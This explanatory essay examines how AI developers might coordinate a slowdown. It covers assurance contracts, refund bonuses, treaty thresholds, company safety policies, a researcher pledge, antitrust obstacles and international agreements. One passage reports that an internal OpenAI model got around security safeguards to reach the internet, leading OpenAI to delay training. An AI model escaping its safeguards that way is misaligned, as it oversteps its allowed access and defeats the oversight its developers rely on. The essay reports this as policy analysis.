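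Money already raised had a much larger effect. Donations were more than five times as high when the centre already had two-thirds of the price as when it had a tenth, although the group had far less left to raise. A conditional pledge could use the same effect if one or two large parties committed before the rest had to decide, but those parties would bear the risk that the pledge was supposed to remove.

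### Treaties with a threshold

Many treaties are assurance contracts between governments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only once at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989. The Paris Agreement of 2015 on climate change needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it met both conditions within a year. Requiring a share of consumption or emissions as well as a number of parties prevents a treaty from binding only small countries.

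The Paris Agreement's quick entry into force is weak evidence that its threshold reassured anyone. Governments set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, so ratifying early carried little risk. Thresholds matter more when the obligations are demanding, and they can then give individual countries a great deal of power. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions and needed ratification by industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36 percent, refused in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in 2005, more than seven years after governments agreed it.

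The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes closest to the mayor's last rule. It takes effect only if all 44 countries that its drafters listed by name, because they had nuclear reactors, ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 but still has no legal force, because several of the 44, including the United States and China, have never ratified it. Most countries stopped testing anyway, so a blocked treaty isn't always useless, but none of them is legally bound to keep from testing in future.

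The Montreal Protocol, by far the most successful of these treaties, relied on much more than its threshold. Members also stopped importing the restricted chemicals, and some products containing them, from countries that had not joined. In the five-developer example, once four developers have signed up, the fifth gets 12 by staying outside and 10 by joining. It would do better to join if the four could impose a loss of more than 2 on it, for example by refusing to trade with it. The threshold brings in enough members to make such a penalty effective, which gives the remaining developers a reason to join.

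Phasing out the chemicals could cost poorer countries more than it was worth. The protocol gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay the added costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The United States was also unusually willing to act. Its government estimated that cutting the chemicals would be worth far more to Americans than it cost even if no other country followed, so it didn't need assurance that others would join. The Montreal Protocol is therefore weak evidence that a threshold can hold together countries that each fear acting alone. It is better evidence that the trade limits and the fund worked.

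### Pledges that grow with others' effort

A pledge with a threshold produces no restraint if too few sign. If it needs four signatures and gets three, all three signers go on racing. Matching offers avoid this because each party promises more restraint for every step that others take.

In the five-developer example, a unit of restraint costs the developer 5 and brings every developer 3, so a developer that restrains alone loses 2. If one rival promises to match it unit for unit, the developer receives 6 and gains 1. Any match above two-thirds of a unit makes restraint worthwhile, since the developer breaks even at two-thirds, where 3 × (1 + 2/3) = 5. Not every rival has to take part, though those that stay out still benefit without restraining themselves.

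Jörg Oechssler and Andreas Reischmann have designed a scheme in which each party sets its own condition for contributing. In the simple version, each party completes the sentence "I will contribute if at least so many of us contribute in total", and the scheme selects the largest group whose conditions are all met. Suppose developers A and B will restrain if at least three developers do in total, C and D if at least four do, and E never. Then A, B, C and D restrain. The developers need not agree on a single threshold beforehand, and none has to restrain on terms it did not accept. But if D insists on five, D drops out because E will not join. That leaves three developers, too few for C, and without C there are too few for A and B, so nobody restrains.

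A more general version, which they developed with Andis Sofianos, allows contributions of different sizes, in the form "I will give this much if the total reaches that much". In theory, people who use the scheme repeatedly and keep adjusting their statements end up at outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the laboratory, groups using either version did better than groups making ordinary voluntary contributions. Repetition is essential, because people start with cautious conditions and relax them as they see what others will accept. Developers could relax their conditions in the same way through regular negotiations if each round covered only a short slowdown.

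In 2007 the European Union committed to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did. It offered to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never considered the condition met and did not adopt the higher target.

One reason may be that the matching rate was far too low to change anyone's decision. The extra ten percentage points came to a little over half a billion tonnes a year, or about 1 percent of the world's emissions. That was what the United States, China and the others stood to gain, between them, by making large and expensive cuts of their own.

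The EU also didn't define "comparable" or "adequately" precisely, and it judged for itself whether others had met the condition. Another government therefore could not know which cut would be enough to bring the EU to 30 percent. A workable conditional pledge needs a trigger, an observable event that brings it into force, and the parties must be able to tell in advance what will count.

The EU had also promised the first 20 percent, most of the cut it was offering, without conditions. This may have earned some trust but left it less to bargain with. Its emissions in 2020 were roughly 30 percent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic, so the higher target may have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. If other governments suspected this, they had even less reason to make concessions in return.

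### What the contract leaves uncovered

An assurance contract makes it safe to sign, but it doesn't protect signers if someone cheats once the pledge is in force. Two signers in an assurance game don't want to cheat, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would like to race in secret. The one that is cheated then gets exactly what it would have got by restraining alone without a contract.

Crowdfunding doesn't have this problem, because the platform collects backers' pledges as soon as the project reaches its target. Lee describes the equivalent for companies that sell shares on condition that enough investors buy. American rules require a third party to hold the investors' money in escrow until the sale succeeds or the investors get it back. Developers can't hand over a year of restraint in advance. They could put a deposit in escrow and forfeit it if they cheated, but someone would still have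 to detect the cheating.

International law also leaves the remaining members bound when others leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and neither departure released the other members. A pledge to restrain AI development could include a clause that frees everyone if membership falls below a minimum. That would limit how long a signer could stay bound without enough others, but it would not recover the ground the signer lost before it learned that others had left. It would also let any signer needed to meet the minimum end the arrangement by leaving.

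An assurance contract gives nothing to a party that restrains before the threshold is reached. Such a contract would not have compensated Anthropic when it put off pretraining its next models, so the payoff for restraining alone would still have been 0. Restraining early may even weaken a party's bargaining position, as it did for the EU, because the party has already given up what it could have offered in exchange for others' restraint. The contract therefore gives a cautious developer a reason to wait, possibly for years. If the other signatures take as long as Kyoto's did, developers will race for seven years before anyone has to slow down.

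## Refund bonuses: paying people to sign a pledge that may fail

A plain assurance contract can fail just because everyone expects it to, and even a little effort or expense in signing can keep people away. In 1998, Tabarrok proposed paying the signers if the contract fails. A contract with this payment is called a dominant assurance contract, and later papers call the payment a refund bonus.

### Ten people and a bonus of 5

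The contract sets the number of signatures it needs, the price each signer pays if enough people sign, and the bonus the organiser pays each signer if too few do. If the contract succeeds, the organiser provides the project, which benefits everyone, including those who refused to sign.

Suppose a project costs 800 and ten people each value it at 100. Each is asked to pledge 80, and the project goes ahead only if all ten sign. If it fails, everyone who signed gets a bonus of 5.

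| The other nine | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 5 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so it is a dominant strategy. Without the bonus, both choices in the second row would yield 0. With the bonus, all ten sign, the project goes ahead and the organiser never pays. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which in theory prevents bank runs without paying out.

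The bonus can be very small, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. In the dike example, the walk to the town hall cost 9, so the bonus would have to be more than 9. People must also trust the organiser to pay, and Tabarrok assumes the contract is enforceable.

People would still sign at a price of 99, and the organiser would keep 190 after paying for the project. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards 80, where the organiser would only break even.

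Now suppose the contract needs only nine signatures, at a price of 89 to cover the cost.

| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 100 |
| 8 | 11 | 0 |
| 7 or fewer | 5 | 0 |

Signing is no longer dominant, because a person who expects all the others to sign does better to refuse and enjoy the project for free. The bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, because in that case anyone could earn 5 by signing. In the remaining stable outcomes, exactly nine people sign and the project goes ahead.

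If the ten can't agree on who stays out, each may sign with the same probability. Signing and refusing are equally good when that probability is about 74 percent, and the contract then succeeds only 22 percent of the time. Without the bonus, the figures would be 53 percent and less than 2 percent. So the bonus makes success much more likely, but the organiser usually has to pay it. Tabarrok sets this case aside because an organiser who knows everyone's valuation would require all ten signatures.

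If the organiser can keep non-signers from using the project, as with a toll bridge, signing is the dominant strategy at any threshold. Restraint in AI is more like a dike, because it also protects developers that refuse to sign.

### When the organiser doesn't know what people want

Requiring every signature is risky if some people may not want the project. One reader of *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, a post about using these contracts to pay for planetary defence, objected in a comment that somebody would refuse for an obscure reason, such as worshipping the asteroid.

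Tabarrok also analyses the case in which valuations are private and the organiser knows only their distribution. In one example, each of 101 people is equally likely to value the project at any amount from 0 to 100, and the project costs nothing to provide. A profit-maximising organiser requires 51 signatures, and people sign if they value the project at 50 or more. The contract then succeeds only half the time, even though a free project is always worth having.

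In this example, a price of 50 requires a bonus of about 50. The organiser collects about 2,700 on average when the contract succeeds and pays out about 2,300 when it fails.

The results are much better when people's valuations are similar. If most are within about 8 points of 50, an organiser who requires all 100 people in a group to sign succeeds about 90 percent of the time. (On the paper's numbers, the chance that any one person signs is over 99 percent, which Tabarrok gives as the chance of success.) Developers that disagree widely about the dangers of AI are probably closer to the first example.

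In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (2014), Robertas Zubrickas lets people choose how much to pledge and makes the bonus proportional to the pledge. Suppose a project costs 300, ten people value it at 60 each, and the bonus is 20 percent. If pledges total only 200, anyone can earn another 10 by pledging 50 more, because the total would still fall short. People seeking bonuses therefore push the total towards 300. Just below the target, a person who has pledged 30 gains 6 if the project fails and 30 if it succeeds, so somebody will gladly add the last unit.

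Refund bonuses work only if their total doesn't exceed the project's net value (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*). If the ten people valued the project at only 340 in total, its net value would be 40, but the bonuses on nearly 300 of pledges would come to almost 60. At least one person would then gain more if the project failed than if it succeeded, and would pledge less.

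A larger bonus within this limit also spreads the cost more fairly. Nobody will pledge so much that they would gain more from the bonus if the project failed than from the project, after paying their pledge, if it succeeded. At 100 percent, the highest rate the original example allows, each person pledges exactly half of what the project is worth to them.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

Cason and Zubrickas ran the first laboratory test, in which people pledged without seeing the running total. Participants responded to bonuses broadly as the theory predicts, but made systematic errors.

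The crowdfunding experiment by Cason and colleagues, in which groups had two minutes to raise 300, also tested bonuses. Some projects offered a bonus of 20 percent of each person's pledges, and others offered this only on pledges made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a project failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
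| Average bonus bill per campaign | 0 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Organiser's average return if a project cost 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Organiser's average return if a project cost 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

The early bonus raised the success rate by more than half. It did at least as well as the bonus on all pledges, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Both bonuses also reduced free riding, cutting the share of members who gave nothing to failed campaigns from about 22 percent to about 8 percent.

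When every pledge could earn a bonus, people tended to wait. Campaigns usually reached the point where one person would gain by paying the rest, but half of those that did took at least 110 of the 120 seconds, and many then failed in the final rush. When only early pledges could earn a bonus, campaigns typically reached that point in 58 seconds, which left about a minute for someone to pay the rest. People kept contributing after the bonus period ended.

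In theory organisers never pay these bonuses, but in the experiment they had to pay in about 40 percent of campaigns when all pledges qualified and in a third when only early ones did. Whether the scheme paid for itself depended on the margin between the 300 raised and the project's cost. At a cost of 273, the early bonus left the organiser about as well off as offering none, while the bonus on all pledges used up most of the return. At a cost of 250, the early bonus was clearly profitable.

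The size of the bonus mattered, although in the simplest theory even a tiny one is enough. When the early bonus was 10 percent, groups funded only 49 percent of projects. A flat payment of 3 for pledging at least 30 produced a success rate of 50 percent, and a payment of 6 produced 63 percent. In a talk at the Foresight Institute, Tabarrok said the experiments showed a gain of about 20 percentage points from any bonus, but the published gains for these smaller and simpler bonuses range from 4 to 20 points.

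The success rate also fell by about one percentage point per round over a session, because people increasingly waited until the last seconds. Every project was worth far more than it cost, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses would also help bad projects get funded.

A newer experiment by the same three economists is the closest test of a party that gains by staying out. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, describes owners of separate assets, such as neighbouring plots of land, who each decide whether to accept an offer. The sale goes through only if enough of them accept, and those who hold out can earn more. By the second half of the sessions, owners offered a refund bonus were making 35 percent more sales and reaching the threshold nearly twice as often as owners without one. This fits the example with nine signatures, in which the bonus makes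 success much more likely but doesn't remove the advantage of being the tenth person.

Field evidence is scarce. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (August 2026) that laboratory experiments show the bonuses work. At the Foresight talk, he was still asking for contacts at crowdfunding companies to run a field experiment. Another participant mentioned a similar case on Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, where projects that promised supporters kickbacks or future free tokens attracted outsized support.

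People may sign only for the bonus, and if enough of them do, the contract succeeds and others have to pay for something they didn't want. Tabarrok calls these signers "force riders" and says economists should study them. But an organiser who risks its own money has some reason to avoid bad projects. *Signaling Quality* (2025) argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, so investors can learn something about the project from the offer. An experiment supports this.

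### A bonus for restraining AI

The scheme below illustrates how this theory could apply to AI developers and is not an existing proposal. In the example with five developers, each gets 10 if all restrain and 0 if the pledge fails. If the pledge needed all five signatures, a bonus of 1 for signing a failed pledge would make signing each developer's dominant strategy. By signing, a developer would get 10 instead of 0 if the others signed, and 1 instead of 0 if any of them didn't.

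In Tabarrok's scheme, the organiser recovers its costs from the price that signers pay. Developers would sign up to restraint instead of paying, so the organiser would earn no revenue and would have to want the restraint for its own sake. A government, a group of governments or a very rich foundation might fill this role. It would need to set the money aside beforehand, since a developer would have little reason to sign for a bonus that a later government might cancel.

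A bonus of a few million dollars would matter little to a company earning tens of billions a year. In theory the bonus only has to make up for the drawbacks of signing, but these go beyond lawyers' fees. A company that signs reveals to investors and rivals that it would accept a slowdown, and it may weaken its position in later negotiations.

The laboratory results suggest offering a larger bonus. Suppose a six-month slowdown would cost each company $4 billion. A bonus of 20 percent, the rate that worked well in the experiment, would be $800 million each, or $3.2 billion if four of the five signed. A large government could afford that, but few foundations could. The experiment involved students and small sums, so the percentage is only a rough guide. If the developers were states that feared for their security, money might matter little.

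The organiser would also be paying companies that were still racing. A guarantee pays a lone restrainer for holding back, but a refund bonus pays signers after the pledge has failed, when none of them has to restrain. The signers could spend the $3.2 billion on more computing power. The organiser could require them to spend it on safety research, but a company could then cut its own safety budget by the same amount. A developer that had restrained without waiting for the pledge to take effect would get no more than any other signer, so the bonus would do little to cover its losses.

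A developer might also sign only to collect the bonus. Suppose one of the five expects to win the race and would be worse off by 20 if the pledge took effect. With a bonus of 1, signing is worthwhile if it thinks the chance that the other four will sign is below about 5 percent. With a bonus of 5, it would sign at anything below 20 percent. A larger bonus therefore attracts more insincere signatures. If the other four did sign, the pledge would bind the developer to a slowdown it never wanted, and it would have a strong motive to cheat.

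If the same developer expects the other four to sign, it will refuse, however large the bonus for a failed pledge. Its signature would complete the pledge, so it would lose 20 and receive no bonus. Without its signature the pledge would fail, and the organiser would have to pay the four who signed every time it made the offer. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) notes that the crowdfunding literature had not dealt with people who would lose if a project went ahead. To persuade such a developer to sign, the organiser would have to pay it more than 20 if the pledge succeeded, or penalise it for refusing.

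Lowering the threshold to four would stop that developer from blocking the pledge, but every developer would again prefer to be the one left outside. The bonus doesn't change that preference either, because once four others have signed, the pledge succeeds whatever the fifth does, and no bonus is paid. Bonuses can overcome doubt about whether others will sign, but they don't remove the incentive to race while others hold back.

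The contract also needs a deadline, since without one nobody can say that it has failed and the bonuses are due. A failed pledge could still be useful. Tabarrok notes that a failed first round would show the organiser who values the project, because those people would have signed. With developers, refusals would probably be more informative than signatures, because a company might sign just for the money, but one that turned down a large bonus would probably fear that the pledge might succeed.

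## Conditional pledges by AI companies, their staff and governments

The promises AI companies have made are much looser than the contracts described so far, which have a threshold, a deadline and sometimes a bonus. Whether such a promise would protect someone who restrains AI development alone depends on whom it binds, what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and what happens if a rival defects.

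### Promises with an escape clause

Several frontier developers publish policies that link safeguards to what their models can do. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company promises to hold it back until certain protections are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included clauses that let them loosen their commitments if a rival shows no restraint. These commitments work like conditional pledges in reverse, because they bind the company from the start and weaken if others race.

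In a footnote to its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. *Time* magazine reported that the company now promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic judges both conditions itself. The first condition limits how much the company would lose by delaying, since a leading company can slow down for a while before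 anyone overtakes it. But when companies are only a few months apart, each can reasonably doubt that it is ahead, and a promise like this doesn't require a company with that doubt to delay.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets stricter terms for relaxing safety requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own requirements only if it announces the change, doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

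Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and three companies all start at 8. If one drops to 3 and the other two both have this clause, the last condition would let them drop to just above 3. The condition about overall risk ought to stop them much earlier, but each company would assess that risk for itself.

These escape clauses are badly suited to deterring rivals, though such a clause could in principle do so, as the threat to resume racing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When a company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released something dangerous, the public bears most of the extra risk and the rival loses very little.

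### Would you stop if the others did?

In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if every other major developer did. At Davos the following January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and every country joined, and he said he thought he would. At the same meeting, Amodei said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if China could not buy advanced chips.

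By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that the world should have the option of a pause. In a report published a day earlier, OpenAI instead wanted democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, however, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

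None of these answers specifies a date, the parties or who would judge whether the condition has been met. Hassabis accepted the condition that every company and every country must join, so one refusal would release him. This is the same as the mayor's last rule in Tabarrok's dike example. Such an answer is very easy to give, but it may help a little if each company has been racing partly because it assumed the others would never stop.

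Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a more definite scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A failed test triggers the pause, so no minimum number of signatures is needed first. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

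| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | What it risks by carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision | Public criticism |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | A claim for breach of contract |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | A dispute with the auditor, and exposure |
| Legal requirement | The law | Legal penalties |

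The scheme makes it easier for a developer to admit a problem, because one whose model fails a test doesn't have to stop alone. But the pause covers only similar models. If the leader's model fails, a rival six months behind can keep working until it has a comparable one. The leader then loses up to six months of its lead, so it has a reason to test gently or to argue about what counts as a failure. An outside auditor would help prevent both.

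### Slowing down in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

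Only the first step was really a pledge, and it was unconditional. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, agreed that development needed to slow. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments concern how carefully companies work, so a company could keep all of them without slowing development.

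In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A few days later it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks and, in the words of OpenAI's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would be good enough to start again, and it made neither decision conditional on its rivals.

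Anthropic's November measures were also unilateral. It put off pretraining from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days.

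Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time such measures buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, which come from very wide ranges:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
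| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

For these figures, Lifland assumes that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress and, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The six-week delay to pretraining postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by far less, a median of two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

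The pretraining delay gains little time because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January will benefit from those improvements. The 14-day wait applies to every new model and slows the research itself. Neither comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped in September would greatly reduce the danger.

It is harder to estimate how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei weighed the six weeks against a lead that rarely exceeds a few months, but if the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only days, Anthropic may not have lost six weeks of research lead either. Customers will probably still get the next generation later than they otherwise would. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the more than 100 people moved to safety work came from the teams for reinforcement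 learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). The company therefore gave up some of the staff who make its models more capable. In return, it can point to some results, including more than 18,000 security problems that it found and fixed in its own systems, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The same article reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause really hurt it competitively.

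Both companies could afford the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record eleven days before its announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had put off its listing while it continued its safety work. A developer that needed to raise money that month might have been much less willing to delay for six weeks.

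Nobody yet knows whether rivals used Anthropic's delay to pull ahead. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety improved. They supported slowing down in general terms but did not match Anthropic's delay.

Lifland would have companies go much further, pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He then recommends trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China seems determined to race, development should resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. This is a conditional pledge in which one side restrains itself first and reserves the right to resume. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader loses little by trying this, but the risk is greater if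 the lead is short or the rival's progress is hidden, because the leader may learn too late that the rival did not follow.

### A pledge by the researchers

Companies may hesitate to make pledges that their employees would make. A proposal that circulated in May 2026 would let individual researchers pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough of their peers at all the frontier laboratories made the same pledge. Its author suggests covering seven companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

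Before the pledge, a survey would ask researchers what conditions they would accept. A website would then show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, so that signers could see when the trigger was near and prepare. Signers who changed jobs would be expected to withdraw.

The anonymity protects signers from their employers but weakens the assurance. If the site shows 98 signatures at "Organisation B" and 4 at "Organisation F", a signer at OpenAI can't tell whether Organisation F is OpenAI's closest rival or a company far behind. The site also has to verify signers' identities, most obviously through their work email accounts, which employers can usually read. Once the pledge took effect, the walkout would identify many signers.

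A signer whose employer objects could be dismissed and lose unvested shares as well as a salary. Researchers on work visas risk more, because an H-1B holder in the United States who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though many now have permanent residence or citizenship. Researchers in China might face trouble with the government as well as their employer.

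An assurance contract ensures that a researcher won't stop work alone, but a thousand people who stop together can still all lose their jobs, so they would also need a guarantee. If 2,000 researchers who earned $600,000 a year stopped for three months, replacing their pay would cost $300 million, and replacing lost shares could cost far more. Money wouldn't solve visa problems, so the guarantee fund would also need other employers willing to sponsor people at short notice. US labour law gives some protection to employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes managers, and a court might not extend it to a protest about what the company makes.

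The pledge may also become less effective over time, because it works only while the companies need their researchers, and AI systems are taking over more of the work. Progress also depends on computing power, so a company could maintain much of its progress with a smaller staff. If the second tier of developers is two to five months behind, a year-long stoppage would have to include them, or it would just change who leads.

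The number of signatures may be the most useful part of such a pledge. A researcher who accepts a personal risk, even a conditional one, gives stronger evidence of concern about AI than one who signs an open letter. A very low number would also be informative, although it could reflect fear of dismissal as much as a lack of concern.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Conditional pledges between companies raise a legal problem that a lone pause doesn't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to limit output. Because a joint pause is an agreement not to develop and sell products, Felstead argues that a court might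 put it in that category.

A company that stops on its own runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing. Of Alaga and Schuett's versions, a formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. The mutual auditor is easier to defend because each developer signs only with the auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Felstead explains that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defecting that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

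Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might decide differently if the risks were catastrophic and fell on people who never bought the product. But a company that loses must pay three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may prefer not to test the argument in court.

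On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and seek treble damages and an injunction. Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as its acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's answer that OpenAI would not wait for one as proof of intent.

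The lawsuit challenges the basic mechanism of conditional pledges. A company that says "we will slow down if you do" is trying to change its rivals' beliefs, and the plaintiffs treat that statement as an invitation to collude. If they win, companies will have good reason to announce only unconditional steps, as Anthropic did in November, and those steps will be small because nobody has promised to match them.

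AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies that agree to slow down also agree not to threaten one another's position, and they might want to keep newcomers out too.

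For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists in November whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could serve the same purpose under existing law. A third doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition, and preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

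Several of them suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. Such a letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so four subscribers could still sue. Companies can also register a joint research venture under a federal law that limits damages to the actual loss, but that law doesn't protect an agreement to restrict each other's separate research. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues, more optimistically, that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies probably have plenty of room to share test methods and much less to agree on how fast to develop AI.

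An earlier Lawfare article recommends a safe harbour, a defined area of legally protected conduct, modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey a legal mandate aren't conspiring, and the mandate would also bind developers that would never have signed a pledge. Congress shows little sign of passing such a law soon.

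A government guarantee should be easier to defend under antitrust law than an assurance contract, because each developer could decide alone whether to rely on it, without agreeing anything with competitors. But the government would need to deal with each developer separately. Courts have sometimes found an illegal agreement where competitors made matching deals with the same middleman, each knowing that the others were doing so.

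### Terms between states

Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from making agreements with one another. In September Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian states by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. In the payoff table, a modest slowdown keeps c − d small, so a state that restrains alone for a while loses little.

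In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a far more demanding draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement's members would ban AI training above a set amount of computation, stop research that leads towards superintelligence, and track advanced chips so that inspectors from a technical body they set up could check how the chips are used.

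The draft relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, so in practice the agreement could not begin without both, whereas the Kyoto Protocol could begin without a major power. This gives the United States and China each a veto. Neither has to restrain AI development before the other, and the draft offers no reward for doing so.

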